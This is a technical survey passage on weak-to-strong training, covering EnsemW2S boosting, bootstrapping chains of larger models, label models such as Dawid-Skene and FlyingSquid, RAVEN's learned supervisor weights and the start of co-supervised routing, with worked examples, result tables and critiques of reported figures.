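AdaBoost expects one class per example, but a language model's answer is a sequence of tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of thousands. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2026) therefore treat every token of a correct answer as a separate example:

1. Give all answer tokens in the labelled questions the same weight. Measure ε_pre, the share of them that the weak model gets wrong before any fine-tuning.
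2. Draw a sample of tokens according to their weights, put them back into their sentences, and fine-tune a new weak model with a loss that counts only the sampled tokens.
3. Have this model predict each answer token from the question and the correct preceding tokens. Its error ε_t is the total weight of the tokens it gets wrong. Stop if ε_t is at least ε_pre.
4. Otherwise, give the model a vote of α_t, multiply the weights of the tokens it got wrong by e^α_t, rescale, and return to step 2.

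The vote is

α_t = log((1 − ε_t) / ε_t) + log(ε_pre / (1 − ε_pre))

The second term is needed because a small model may get more than half of the tokens wrong, and ordinary AdaBoost would reject such a model. The usual version for c classes adds log(c − 1), so that a model only has to beat random guessing. With thousands of possible tokens, log(c − 1) is so large that every model gets nearly the same vote. EnsemW2S instead requires a model to beat the pretrained one. If the pretrained model gets 80 percent of tokens wrong, a new model with a weighted error of 0.4 gets a vote of 1.79, and one with an error of 0.7 still gets 0.54. In both cases, the update puts exactly 80 percent of the weight on the tokens that the latest model got wrong.

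The supervisors label a new question by writing one answer together. At each step, every supervisor produces a probability distribution over the next token. EnsemW2S multiplies each distribution by that supervisor's vote, adds the results, rescales the total and samples a token from it. All the supervisors then continue from that token. On multiple-choice questions, the method converts the generated answer into the best-matching option. The student trains on the result as a hard label.

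Agrawal and colleagues prove that the supervisors' combined error on their training tokens falls exponentially with the number of rounds if each new model is clearly better than the pretrained one. A further bound extends this to new questions of the same kind. Neither result covers the student or questions harder than those the supervisors trained on.

### Easy questions for supervisors, hard ones for the student

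Human supervisors may have reliable answers only to the easier questions in a field. To imitate this, Agrawal and colleagues train the supervisors on easy questions and have them label hard ones for the student, which is also tested on hard questions. Math-mc, a mathematics dataset, comes with difficulty ratings. For the other datasets, they split the data into several parts, train a small model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. Questions the small model gets wrong count as hard.

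The hard questions are therefore ones chosen because a model similar to the supervisors failed on them. The effect is extreme on SciQ, the science dataset, which Agrawal and colleagues converted to two classes. A GPT-2 supervisor answered only 36 percent of the hard SciQ questions correctly, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The main experiments use Qwen2.5-3B for the supervisors and Qwen2.5-7B for the student. All the supervisors have the same size and architecture, so any differences in strength come from the emphasis of their training data. In the table, "random" means that the supervisors' training questions and the test questions are equally hard, and "hard" refers to the split by difficulty. The last three rows are for models trained on Math-mc and tested on mathematics questions from MMLU, a separate exam benchmark. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

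| Test | Single supervisor | Ensemble | Student of single supervisor | Student of ensemble | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, random | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz, random | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-mc, random | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |
| ARC, hard | 43.0 | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 51.2 |
| Quartz, hard | 81.0 | 82.0 | 83.3 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Math-mc, hard | 50.2 | about 54 | 55.9 | 59.7 | 60.9 |
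| MMLU elementary | 71.4 | 73.3 | 73.9 | 76.2 | 75.7 |
| MMLU high school | 50.0 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU college | 33.0 | 37.0 | 46.0 | 47.0 | 47.5 |

The 50.2 percent figure comes from an appendix, and "about 54" adds to it the gain that Agrawal and colleagues state in their text. The paper's main table instead gives the supervisors 33 and 37 percent on hard Math-mc questions, but these are the same scores as in its row for college mathematics and look like a copying error.

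The ensemble's student beat the single supervisor's student on all nine tests, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. The single supervisor is the first model in the sequence, which trains on the data without reweighting and is probably the most accurate individually. Its student is therefore a fair stand-in for the best supervisor's student, and by that comparison boosting does better than using the best supervisor alone. The consistency of the gains is more persuasive than any single gain, since several are only about a point and the last four tests all depend on training with the easy Math-mc questions.

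The contribution of the weighted votes is less clear. When Agrawal and colleagues gave five Qwen2.5-3B supervisors equal votes, accuracy on the random Quartz split fell to 76.0 percent, five points below the single supervisor and nine below the EnsemW2S ensemble. But EnsemW2S uses a validation set to choose how many supervisors to include, up to five, while the equal-vote version always uses five, so some of the difference could come from leaving out poor late models. In separate experiments with the Pythia family, the votes were mostly between 9 and 11, so the supervisors counted almost equally. Votes of that size also multiply the weight of a misclassified token by roughly 8,000 to 60,000, which would make each new model train almost entirely on its predecessor's mistakes.

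### Is the student still worth training?

On five of the nine tests, the ensemble of 3-billion-parameter models did better than the 7-billion-parameter student of a single supervisor, though never by much more than a point. Agrawal and colleagues take this as evidence that combining weak models can achieve about as much as weak-to-strong training. Training a student is still useful, because the student trained on the ensemble's labels beat the ensemble on every test. The student also needs less compute to run, since an ensemble of five 3-billion-parameter supervisors has to run 15 billion parameters for every token.

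However, the student had an advantage over students in most weak-to-strong experiments, because it also trained on the supervisors' own training questions, with true labels. Agrawal and colleagues also report a 7-billion-parameter model trained on "weak experts' labeled data". Their table caption describes this as training on weak labels, but the phrase more naturally means that the model saw only the questions with true labels. If so, on the eight tests other than hard Math-mc, a single supervisor's labels added at most two points to what the student could learn from the true labels, and the ensemble's labels added between 1.3 and 4.6. On the random ARC split, for example, the pretrained model scored 45.5 percent, true labels on the supervisors' questions raised this to 56.0, and the ensemble's labels raised it to 58.7, so most of the improvement came from the true labels.

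The Pythia experiments remove this advantage by training the student only on the supervisors' labels. The table shows Quartz results for a student with 2.8 billion parameters, averaged over three runs.

| Supervisor size and split | Single supervisor | Ensemble | Student of single supervisor | Student of ensemble | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M, random | 58.3 | 59.2 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 73.4 |
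| 1B, random | 62.1 | 62.8 | 61.5 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| 1.4B, random | 69.6 | 70.7 | 67.9 | 68.9 | 73.8 |
| 410M, hard | 51.0 | 49.9 | 54.5 | 55.4 | 70.2 |
| 1B, hard | 54.1 | 52.3 | 58.1 | 59.4 | 73.1 |
| 1.4B, hard | 59.7 | 59.8 | 62.5 | 63.0 | 73.2 |

On the random split, the student added little. With 1.4-billion-parameter supervisors, the ensemble's student did worse than both the ensemble and a single supervisor. On the hard questions, the student beat the ensemble every time, by three to seven points. It had trained on questions like those in the test, while the supervisors had seen only easy ones. The student therefore helped most on questions harder than those its supervisors had trained on, which is the situation weak-to-strong training is meant for. It still scored at least ten points below the ceiling.

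Boosting made the two smaller supervisors slightly less accurate on hard questions, yet their students improved, so more accurate labels can't explain the gains. Perhaps the combination made mistakes that were harder for the student to copy, although some of the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

Scoring by tokens can also make the supervisors look better than they are. With supervisors of 70 million parameters on the random split, three rounds of boosting raised the share of correct tokens from 18 to 26 percent. The share of questions answered correctly rose only from 50.2 to 50.6 percent, which is close to guessing because Quartz questions have two options.

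### The larger gains in the first version

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2024) claimed relative improvements of up to 14 percent over the baseline when they first presented *EnsemW2S*. The revised paper (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports a largest in-distribution gain for a student of 3.2 percentage points, and the published version keeps that figure. The two figures are not directly comparable because their units differ. The early experiments also used GPT-2 and Pythia models and did not give the student any true labels.

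The larger figure comes from ordinary AdaBoost on the two-class SciQ task, without the token-level changes. These are four of the ten pairs of models on the random split:

| Supervisor → student | Student of first supervisor | Student after ten rounds | Best student in any round | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 → GPT-2 medium | 59.0 | 62.2 | 64.1 | 66.5 |
| GPT-2 → Qwen1.5-1.8B | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.4 | 84.2 |
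| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 large | 62.6 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| GPT-2 large → Qwen1.5-1.8B | 74.9 | 75.5 | 76.6 | 84.2 |

The rise from 64.6 to 73.4 is 8.8 percentage points, or 14 percent of the starting score. It depends on picking the student's best round, which requires true labels. Averaged over all ten pairs, the gain is 4.2 points with the best round and 3.0 points after a fixed ten rounds. For its main experiments, the published version chooses the number of rounds on a validation set that resembles the supervisors' training data, which is closer to what is possible in practice.

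The early version reports that every round after the first improved on the baseline, but its detailed results include exceptions. With GPT-2 large supervising Qwen1.5-1.8B, the student did worse than the baseline in every round from two to six.

These results seem to contradict those of Sang and colleagues, who found that AdaBoost reduced student accuracy on the same dataset. The baselines may explain part of the disagreement. In three of the ten pairs, the student of the first supervisor was less accurate than the supervisor, so boosting had an unusually low baseline to improve on. In Sang and colleagues' experiments, students trained by a single GPT-2 small supervisor scored between 65.9 and 68.2 percent, while the best boosted GPT-2 students of the same supervisor in the 2024 version scored between 64.1 and 66.3 percent. The data splits and training settings differ, but boosting may have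 recovered accuracy that better training of the baseline would also have provided.

On SciQ's hard questions, no student in any round scored above 52 percent, and most scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing. An average relative gain of 3 percent has little practical value at that level of accuracy.

### Passing labels up a chain of larger models

Boosting tries to improve the labels while keeping the supervisors the same size, whereas bootstrapping keeps the original labels and narrows the capability gap between each supervisor and its student. Bootstrapping is an old idea in alignment research. People would align a model only slightly more capable than themselves, use it to help align a more capable one, and continue in this way.

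Burns and colleagues tested this with a sequence of models from the GPT-4 family. Only the smallest model learned from true labels. It then labelled data for a somewhat larger model, which labelled data for the next, and so on. Each chain had three training steps, passing through two intermediate sizes before reaching the largest model. This is the clearest use of supervisors of increasing size, although each student learns from only one supervisor.

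Bootstrapping improved student accuracy on chess puzzles. When the smallest model supervised much larger ones directly, student accuracy levelled off as the gap in size grew. With intermediate steps, accuracy kept rising, and the improvement was greatest for the largest students. Preliminary experiments showed only small gains on the language tasks and none on reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues attribute the difference to how PGR changes with the size gap between supervisor and student. On chess, students recovered much more of the performance gap when they were close in size to their supervisors, so several small steps could work better than one large step. On the other tasks, PGR stayed about the same or rose as the size gap widened.

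Suppose, for illustration, that the smallest model scores 40 and the ceilings of the next three are 50, 60 and 70. If each short step in the chain has a PGR of 0.4, the three students score 44, 50.4 and 58.2. If the largest model were instead trained directly on the smallest model's labels with a PGR of 0.1, it would score only 43. But if the short steps have a PGR of 0.2 and direct training has a PGR of 0.5, the largest model scores 50.5 through the chain and 55 through direct training.

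The explanation is less complete for reward modelling, where PGR was usually around 0.1. If it were 0.1 at every step of the same example, the chain would end at 45.6, better than the 43 from direct training. Since Burns and colleagues saw no improvement, the later steps probably recovered less than the first, possibly because an intermediate student makes its supervisor's mistakes consistent and therefore easy for the next model to copy.

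Jeon and colleagues later used bootstrapping, in which an intermediate model relabels the data for the student, as a baseline for image and text classification under distribution shift. Their method, which learns how much weight to give each supervisor, did better on both. This is understandable, because if the first supervisors mislabel unfamiliar data, relabelling by a larger model doesn't directly show which of them to trust. The researchers left bootstrapping out of their preference-alignment experiments because they considered it unsuitable for that task.

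## Learning how much to trust each supervisor

Weighting the supervisors stops several weak ones from outvoting a strong one. Without true labels, the only evidence for setting the weights is how often the supervisors agree with one another and with the student. Label models use only the agreement among supervisors. RAVEN, a method from Jeon and colleagues, adjusts the weights during training according to how closely each supervisor's labels match the student's predictions.

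### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their model treats the true class of each example as hidden. It has two sets of unknowns: dₖ, the share of examples whose true class is k, and Aₘ(j, k), the probability that supervisor m answers j when the truth is k. The probability of a particular set of labels l₁, …, l_M is

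P(l₁, …, l_M) = Σₖ dₖ · A₁(l₁, k) · … · A_M(l_M, k)

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the supervisors' errors are independent once the true class is fixed. If the true answer is "yes", one supervisor missing it must not make another more likely to miss it. The model also assumes that a supervisor is equally reliable on every example of a class, whether easy or hard.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of fitting the model, an alternating procedure called expectation maximisation (EM). One step uses the current accuracy estimates to calculate how probable each class is for each example. The next step uses those probabilities in place of true labels to re-estimate the accuracies. For example, suppose supervisors currently estimated to be 80, 70 and 60 percent accurate label an example "yes", "no" and "no". If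 the classes are equally common, the odds of "yes" are (0.8/0.2) · (0.3/0.7) · (0.4/0.6), or about 1.14, so the best supervisor narrowly outweighs the other two. EM can settle on a poor solution, so the starting point matters.

The full model needs many examples because each supervisor has a table of K² probabilities for K classes. A simpler version gives each supervisor a single accuracy and assumes that its errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. With two classes and three supervisors, one can then find the accuracies directly. Two supervisors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

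g₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If a = 2p − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy 1, this becomes a₁a₂ = 2g₁₂ − 1. Suppose supervisors 1 and 2 agree on 62 percent of examples, 1 and 3 on 56 percent, and 2 and 3 on 54 percent. The three products are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, and

a₁ = √(0.24 · 0.12 / 0.08) = 0.6

which means that supervisor 1 is 80 percent accurate. The same calculation gives 70 percent for supervisor 2 and 60 percent for supervisor 3. The agreement rates would be identical if the accuracies were 20, 30 and 40 percent, so one must also assume that the supervisors are better than chance on the whole.

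The estimates are sensitive to noise when supervisors are weak. If the last agreement rate were 53 percent instead of 54, the estimate for supervisor 1 would rise from 80 to almost 85 percent. With 5,000 examples, as in the SciQ experiments, an agreement rate of this size has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

### What FlyingSquid adds

FlyingSquid, the label model that Cui and colleagues used as a baseline, is based on this three-way calculation. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to every suitable group of three sources and takes the mean or median of the results. Using one arbitrary group per source instead lowered scores by 23.8 points on average. FlyingSquid computes the answer from a formula, without the repeated updates of EM or gradient descent, and on simpler tasks it ran 170 times faster on average than an earlier method. It also lets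 sources abstain, and users can list which sources are likely to make related errors.

Fu and colleagues tested FlyingSquid with sources such as hand-written rules and crowd workers. On seven tasks, they compared a model trained on FlyingSquid's labels with one trained on majority votes, using F1, a score that penalizes both missed positives and false alarms. FlyingSquid's labels raised F1 by about 30 points or more on the three tasks where at most 12 percent of examples were positive, and by 0.5 to 4.0 points on the other four, where the classes were closer to balanced.

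This may explain why FlyingSquid gave Cui and colleagues little benefit on SciQ. The classes were balanced and the supervisors were close in accuracy, so even perfect weights would have been nearly equal.

### When supervisors share mistakes

Agreement is evidence of accuracy only if supervisors have no other reason to agree. Suppose supervisor 1 is 80 percent accurate and the other two are 60 percent accurate. If their errors were independent, the two weaker supervisors would agree on 52 percent of examples. If they share enough mistakes to agree on 80 percent, the three-way formula gives accuracy estimates of 89 percent for each of them and 58 percent for supervisor 1. A weighted vote based on these estimates would nearly always follow the two weaker supervisors.

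One cannot detect the mistake from the agreement rates, because three independent supervisors with accuracies of 58, 89 and 89 percent would produce the same rates. A user can specify that two sources are related, but FlyingSquid then needs other, unrelated sources to compare them with. More unlabelled data does not solve the problem either. Fu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of a model trained on FlyingSquid's labels. Part of the bound shrinks as the number of examples grows, but the part that measures how poorly the label model fits the real distribution does not.

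The effect could be large for the SciQ supervisors, which were between 69 and 73 percent accurate and agreed on about 75 percent of the test examples. If every pair agreed at that rate, the formula would estimate each supervisor's accuracy at about 85 percent. The resulting labels would be far too confident, even if the estimates ranked the supervisors correctly.

### Training the student and the weights together

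A label model of this kind estimates the supervisors' accuracies from their labels alone. A strong student may be able to use the examples to resolve disputed labels, so it makes sense to estimate the accuracies while training the student.

Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, did this for radiologists who disagreed about whether a suspicious region was cancerous. They gave each radiologist two accuracies, α on cancerous regions and β on benign ones, and trained a classifier alongside them. After each update, the estimated log-odds that a region is cancerous are

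student's log-odds + c + Σⱼ yⱼ · [log(αⱼ / (1 − αⱼ)) + log(βⱼ / (1 − βⱼ))]

Here yⱼ is 1 if radiologist j labels the region cancerous and 0 otherwise, and c is the same for every region. When α and β are equal, the radiologists' weights are proportional to the ideal weights for a vote, log(p / (1 − p)). The student's prediction counts as additional evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that joint methods often do better than methods that combine the labels first, possibly because joint methods use the content of the examples.

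Raykar and colleagues still assume that the radiologists make errors independently, though they acknowledge that this is not true in general. For instance, nearly all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their labels agree more on some cases than on others.

### RAVEN step by step

RAVEN also trains the student and the weights together, but it has no explicit model of the supervisors' errors. Jeon and colleagues designed it for distribution shift. The procedure is as follows:

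1. Train several weak models on the original data with true labels, and have each produce soft labels for the new data.
2. Find the examples on which all the supervisors choose the same class. Train the student on these alone, with equal weights, for between 10 and 50 percent of the training run.
3. Switch to all the examples. For each small batch, combine the soft labels using the current weights, then take one gradient step on the student and one on the weights.
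4. Replace any weight below one millionth with one millionth, rescale the weights to sum to one, and continue with the next batch.

Step 2 includes a warm-up because an untrained student's predictions are almost arbitrary. If the supervisor weights could change immediately, they might favour whichever supervisor happened to agree with those predictions.

The loss for both the student and the weights is

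loss(s, θ) = CE(s, Σᵢ θᵢwᵢ), with Σᵢ θᵢ = 1

As before, s is the student's prediction and wᵢ is the label from supervisor i. The weight θᵢ applies to all of that supervisor's labels. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so for a fixed student this becomes

loss = Σᵢ θᵢCᵢ

where Cᵢ is the average cross-entropy between the student's predictions and supervisor i's labels. If the three values of C are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, equal weights give a loss of 0.67, and putting all the weight on the first supervisor gives 0.5. No mixture can do better than that. Minimising the loss fully would therefore always select a single supervisor, the one closest to the student. In Raykar and colleagues' method, by contrast, a less accurate annotator keeps a smaller but useful weight.

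RAVEN can still end with a mixture because it takes small steps and stops. In the example, if the student did not change and the weights had a learning rate of 0.001, the third supervisor's weight would fall to the minimum after about 700 steps and the second's after about 2,100. With a learning rate a thousand times smaller, the weights would barely move. Jeon and colleagues considered both rates in their image experiments and chose settings by the loss on held-out data. They do not state whether they calculated that loss with true labels.

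The "closest" supervisor here is the one with the lowest cross-entropy, which may not be the one whose probabilities best match the student's. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, a supervisor that gives it 0.9 has a lower cross-entropy (0.36) than one that also gives it 0.8 (0.50). The weights therefore favour confident supervisors that choose the same classes as the student.

This applies to the image experiments. For text classification, RAVEN averages the supervisors' raw scores before turning them into probabilities, so the loss is no longer linear in the weights.

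### Why the closest supervisor might be the best

Jeon and colleagues explain why the best supervisor should get the highest weight. They assume that the supervisors' average usually picks the same class as the best supervisor, and that the best supervisor is more confident than the rest. A student trained on the average then resembles the best supervisor, so that supervisor gains weight, and the student comes to resemble it even more.

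The same feedback could favour a worse supervisor if most supervisors share an error. Suppose three supervisors are all correct on 70 percent of examples. On another 20 percent, the first two make the same mistake and only the third is right. On the last 10 percent, only the third is wrong. The third supervisor is the best, with 90 percent accuracy against 80 percent for each of the others. But a student that copied the majority would agree with the first two on every example and with the third on only 70 percent. The weights would therefore move away from the best supervisor.

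The warm-up gives the student a chance to avoid this. The student trains on the 70 percent of examples where the supervisors agree, then has to rely on its pretraining to generalise to the rest. If it gets more than half of the disputed examples right, its choices match the third supervisor more often than the other two. The warm-up cannot help with mistakes that all the supervisors share, since those examples count as agreed.

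### Results on images from new sources

The main tests used photographs of wildlife from new camera locations (iWildCam), tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) and satellite images from a different period (FMoW). The supervisors were copies of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, trained with different seeds and settings. The student was DINO, a much stronger vision model, and only a final linear layer was trainable.

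These supervisors were almost equally accurate on familiar data, so they differed in strength mainly because some were more accurate than others on the shifted data. The standard deviation of their accuracy on that data was 6.6 percentage points for iWildCam, 5.2 for Camelyon17 and 2.9 for FMoW.

The table gives accuracy in percent. The ensemble methods used three supervisors and the scores are averages of ten runs.

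| Model | iWildCam | Camelyon17 | FMoW | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' mean | 43.8 | 66.9 | 26.2 | 45.6 |
| Student of one supervisor | 46.8 | 67.8 | 25.7 | 46.8 |
| Student of one supervisor, confidence loss | 48.0 | 68.9 | 24.8 | 47.2 |
| Student of equally weighted supervisors | 49.4 | 72.2 | 27.5 | 49.7 |
| RAVEN student | 52.8 | 73.7 | 29.5 | 52.0 |
| Student of the best supervisor | 53.2 | 73.2 | 28.6 | 51.7 |
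| Ceiling | 94.8 | 97.9 | 59.7 | 84.1 |

The averages here are calculated from the three datasets. The averages in the paper's main table, 51.5 for RAVEN and 81.2 for the ceiling, do not match the table's rows.

Average PGR was 1.8 percent with one supervisor, 10.4 percent with equal weights and 16.1 percent with RAVEN. Jeon and colleagues describe RAVEN's advantage over equal weights as a 55 percent improvement in PGR, which is an absolute gain of 5.7 points of PGR, or 2.3 points of accuracy. The student is still 32 points below the ceiling. The gains of 1.5 to 3.4 points on individual datasets are comparable to the standard deviations between runs, mostly around 3 points. The runs were not fully independent because they shared some supervisors.

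Jeon and colleagues also tested RAVEN on the corrupted photographs on which students trained by a single supervisor had often done worse than that supervisor. The RAVEN student beat the supervisors' mean accuracy on 17 of 19 kinds of corruption, but the margin was about a point or less on 15 of those 17.

With no distribution shift, learned weights made little difference, because learning which supervisor to trust helps little when they are all almost equally good. On ImageNet, RAVEN with three supervisors scored 67.9 percent, compared with 67.1 for equal weights and 68.3 for a single supervisor with the confidence loss. Using seven supervisors raised RAVEN only to 68.4.

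### Did RAVEN find the best supervisor?

The row for the student of the best supervisor comes from a separate test in which Jeon and colleagues used true labels to choose the supervisor. RAVEN's average was 0.3 points higher than this student's. It scored slightly lower on iWildCam and slightly higher on the other two datasets. These differences are too small to show that combining supervisors beat using the best one alone. But RAVEN reached about the same accuracy without anyone first identifying the best supervisor, while the student of equally weighted supervisors was two points behind.

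The paper does not report the best supervisor's accuracy on these datasets. If supervisor accuracies were normally distributed with the standard deviations above, the best of three would average roughly 49.4 percent on iWildCam, 71.3 on Camelyon17 and 28.6 on FMoW. By that estimate, the RAVEN student probably beat the best supervisor too, though only narrowly on FMoW.

Jeon and colleagues count a run as a hit if the best supervisor ends up with the highest weight. They report that most runs were hits, including every run on FMoW, but do not give a rate for the other datasets. Misses tended to occur when the supervisors differed more in accuracy. The average standard deviation of supervisor accuracy was 7.1 points in hits and 9.8 in misses on iWildCam, and 3.4 in hits and 6.9 in misses on Camelyon17.

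If one supervisor is good and two are poor, the average of all three may look more like the poor ones, which violates the assumption behind RAVEN. The supervisors' individual accuracies in the missed runs would show whether this happened. If it did, RAVEN is least reliable when one supervisor is much better than the others, which is when choosing the right one matters most.

### What each part contributes

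Jeon and colleagues removed and rearranged parts of the method on the same three image datasets.

| Training method | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 46.8 | 1.8 |
| Equal weights, all examples | 49.8 | 10.4 |
| Equal weights, agreed examples only | 50.1 | 11.1 |
| Equal weights, with warm-up | 50.5 | 10.7 |
| Learned weights, no warm-up | 51.4 | 14.3 |
| Learned weights, updated during warm-up too | 50.9 | 12.9 |
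| RAVEN | 52.0 | 16.1 |

Simply averaging three supervisors accounts for more than half of the 5.2-point gain over a single supervisor. Learned weights add another 1.6 points, and the warm-up adds a further 0.6. The warm-up's benefit without learned weights is doubtful. For that setup, the paper reports 74.1 percent accuracy on Camelyon17, which should correspond to a PGR of about 23, but it gives a PGR of 17.2. If the PGR is right, the accuracy was about 72 percent and the warm-up did almost nothing by itself.

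Updating the weights during the warm-up worked worse than keeping them equal. By definition, all the supervisors choose the same class on the warm-up examples, so they differ mainly in confidence. The weights may have shifted towards the most confident supervisor before there was any evidence about which one was right.

Giving each supervisor a separate weight for every example lowered accuracy from 52.0 to 50.1 percent. Jeon and colleagues suggest that so many weights are hard to optimise. The loss may also be a problem, because minimising it example by example would select whichever label best matches the student's current prediction. Training would then mostly reinforce the student's existing predictions. With one weight per supervisor, a supervisor that matches the student on most examples can still correct it on the others. Using a small neural network to set the weights gave scores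 within half a point of the simpler version on each dataset.

### Text classification and preferences

For the text tasks, the supervisors were language models with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. One task was to predict Amazon product ratings from the text of reviews by new reviewers. In another, supervisors were trained on Indian medical exam questions and then labelled questions from an American exam.

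RAVEN can also train a chatbot on preferences. Each supervisor scores two answers, and the weighted scores determine which one the student should prefer. The student then trains with a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. Usually, a fixed constant scales both effects. RAVEN replaces it with the probabilities that the weighted scores assign to each answer being better. This makes the weights part of the loss, so they can be learned. GPT-4o judged how often the student's answers beat those of the same model before training.

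The table gives accuracy for classification and win rate for preferences, both in percent.

| Task and student | Supervisors' mean | Student of one supervisor | Equal weights | RAVEN | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, new reviewers, Llama 8B | 68.2 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 71.1 | 72.2 |
| Reviews, new reviewers, Qwen 7B | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Reviews, new reviewers, Qwen 14B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.7 |
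| Medical exam, Meditron 7B | 25.7 | 26.0 | 25.7 | 26.5 | 27.6 |
| Medical exam, Meditron 70B | 25.7 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 36.4 |
| Reviews, no shift, Llama 8B | 69.7 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Reviews, no shift, Qwen 7B | 67.7 | 68.6 | 68.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Harmlessness, supervisors trained on helpfulness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Human-like answers, supervisors trained on summaries | 57.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 83.0 |
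| Harmlessness, no shift | 59.8 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 67.0 |

RAVEN had the highest score on every task. Jeon and colleagues report that on the five classification tests with a shift, its PGR was 57 percent higher than that of the best rival on each test (55.1 versus 35.0 percent), but the average gain in accuracy was only 0.9 of a point. The medical results add little to the case for RAVEN because most of the scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing on four-option questions.

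The first two review tests are the most impressive. RAVEN beat equal weights by about 2.5 points, and the standard deviations between runs were only around 0.1 to 0.2. Choosing the best supervisor may not explain this gain, because the reported standard deviations of supervisor accuracy were just 0.02 and 0.06 of a point. If the supervisors were that close, relying on the best one should have scored about the same as relying on any other. The warm-up or the different way of averaging text labels could be responsible, but the ablation covers only images.

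On the two preference tasks with a shift, RAVEN's win rate was 1.3 and 2.2 points above the best alternative. The paper again reports relative gains, which average 2.7 percent for win rate and 32.8 percent for PGR across these two tasks. Without a shift, RAVEN's lead was 0.8 points.

Jeon and colleagues also tried eight other pairings of supervisor and student across text and images. The supervisors were GPT-2 or one of two small image networks, and the students varied in size. RAVEN had the highest PGR in every pairing, but its lead over the best rival was usually around a point or less, and never more than 4.3 points. The three supervisors in each pairing were of the same type, so these experiments test whether RAVEN works for different students and supervisors, but not how it handles a small and a large supervisor together.

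### Re-running two rival methods

The evidential method, which had given Cui and colleagues their best classification results, did badly in these experiments. On all seven text classification tests, its student was less accurate than the supervisors were on average. On ImageNet it scored 50.0 percent, five points below the supervisors. It did better on the three shifted image datasets, where the individual rows give an average accuracy of 48.2 percent and a PGR of 5.1, although the paper's summary lists 47.8 and 2.8.

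These results don't necessarily contradict the original ones. Jeon and colleagues wrote their own implementation and mostly used supervisors that differed only by seed and training settings, while Cui and colleagues used five model families. When Jeon and colleagues varied the architecture or the training data, the evidential method came second to RAVEN on average. The number of classes may also matter. Cui and colleagues found that the method's penalty became very large when there were many possible outputs, and they had to scale it down for text generation. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while Cui and colleagues' SciQ experiments had two. But the number of classes would not explain the poor results on reviews, which have few classes.

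Jeon and colleagues also adapted co-supervised learning, Liu and Alahi's method for choosing among specialised supervisors for each example. With five supervisors on Camelyon17 and seven on the other two datasets, it averaged 49.5 percent on the shifted images, while RAVEN averaged 53.6 percent with the same numbers of supervisors. On ImageNet, however, co-supervised learning scored slightly higher, with 68.6 percent to RAVEN's 68.4.

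PGR gives a misleading comparison between the two methods. On FMoW, co-supervised learning scored 28.7 percent with a PGR of 13.2, while RAVEN with three supervisors scored 29.5 percent with a PGR of 10.1. Co-supervised learning has the higher PGR despite its less accurate student because its specialised supervisors were weaker, with an implied average accuracy of about 24 percent, compared with 26 percent for RAVEN's.

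## Choosing a supervisor for each example

RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset. This helps little when the supervisors are specialists, because the most reliable one changes from example to example. Routing picks a supervisor for each example and trains the student on that supervisor's label. It is hard to know which supervisor to pick without true labels.

### Why a vote fails with specialists

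Suppose seven supervisors label a two-class task. Each is 90 percent accurate on its own seventh of the examples and guesses at random on the rest. On any example, six of the seven are guessing, so a majority vote is right only 62.5 percent of the time. With 21 such specialists, the figure falls to 57 percent. A router that always picked the right specialist would produce labels that are 90 percent correct, however many specialists there were.

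Averaging soft labels helps only if the supervisors are unsure outside their specialties, but models are often confident about examples unlike those they trained on.

Voting fails when the specialists are trained on different classes. A supervisor trained only on dog breeds can only label a photograph as a dog breed. Eight supervisors with no classes in common can never agree, so their vote is always an eight-way tie.

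### Replacing the true label with the student's guess

The classical way to use specialists is a mixture of experts. It consists of several models and a router, which looks at the input x and gives expert i a share gᵢ(x) of the decision. When a training example has the true label y, the responsibility of expert i for it is

hᵢ = gᵢ(x) · pᵢ(y | x) / Σⱼ gⱼ(x) · pⱼ(y | x)

where pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives to the true label. If two experts have equal shares and give the true label probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, their responsibilities are 0.86 and 0.14. Training moves the router's shares towards these values and lets each expert learn mainly from the examples it is responsible for. Both steps depend on y, which is exactly what weak-to-strong training lacks.

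Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, put the student's current answer in place of y. They also leave the supervisors unchanged, since they have human specialists in mind, who already exist but whom nobody can improve much further. The procedure alternates between assigning supervisors and training the student, much as expectation maximisation alternates between estimating labels and estimating accuracies:

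1. Train the student on the labels of one generalist supervisor, as in an ordinary weak-to-strong experiment.
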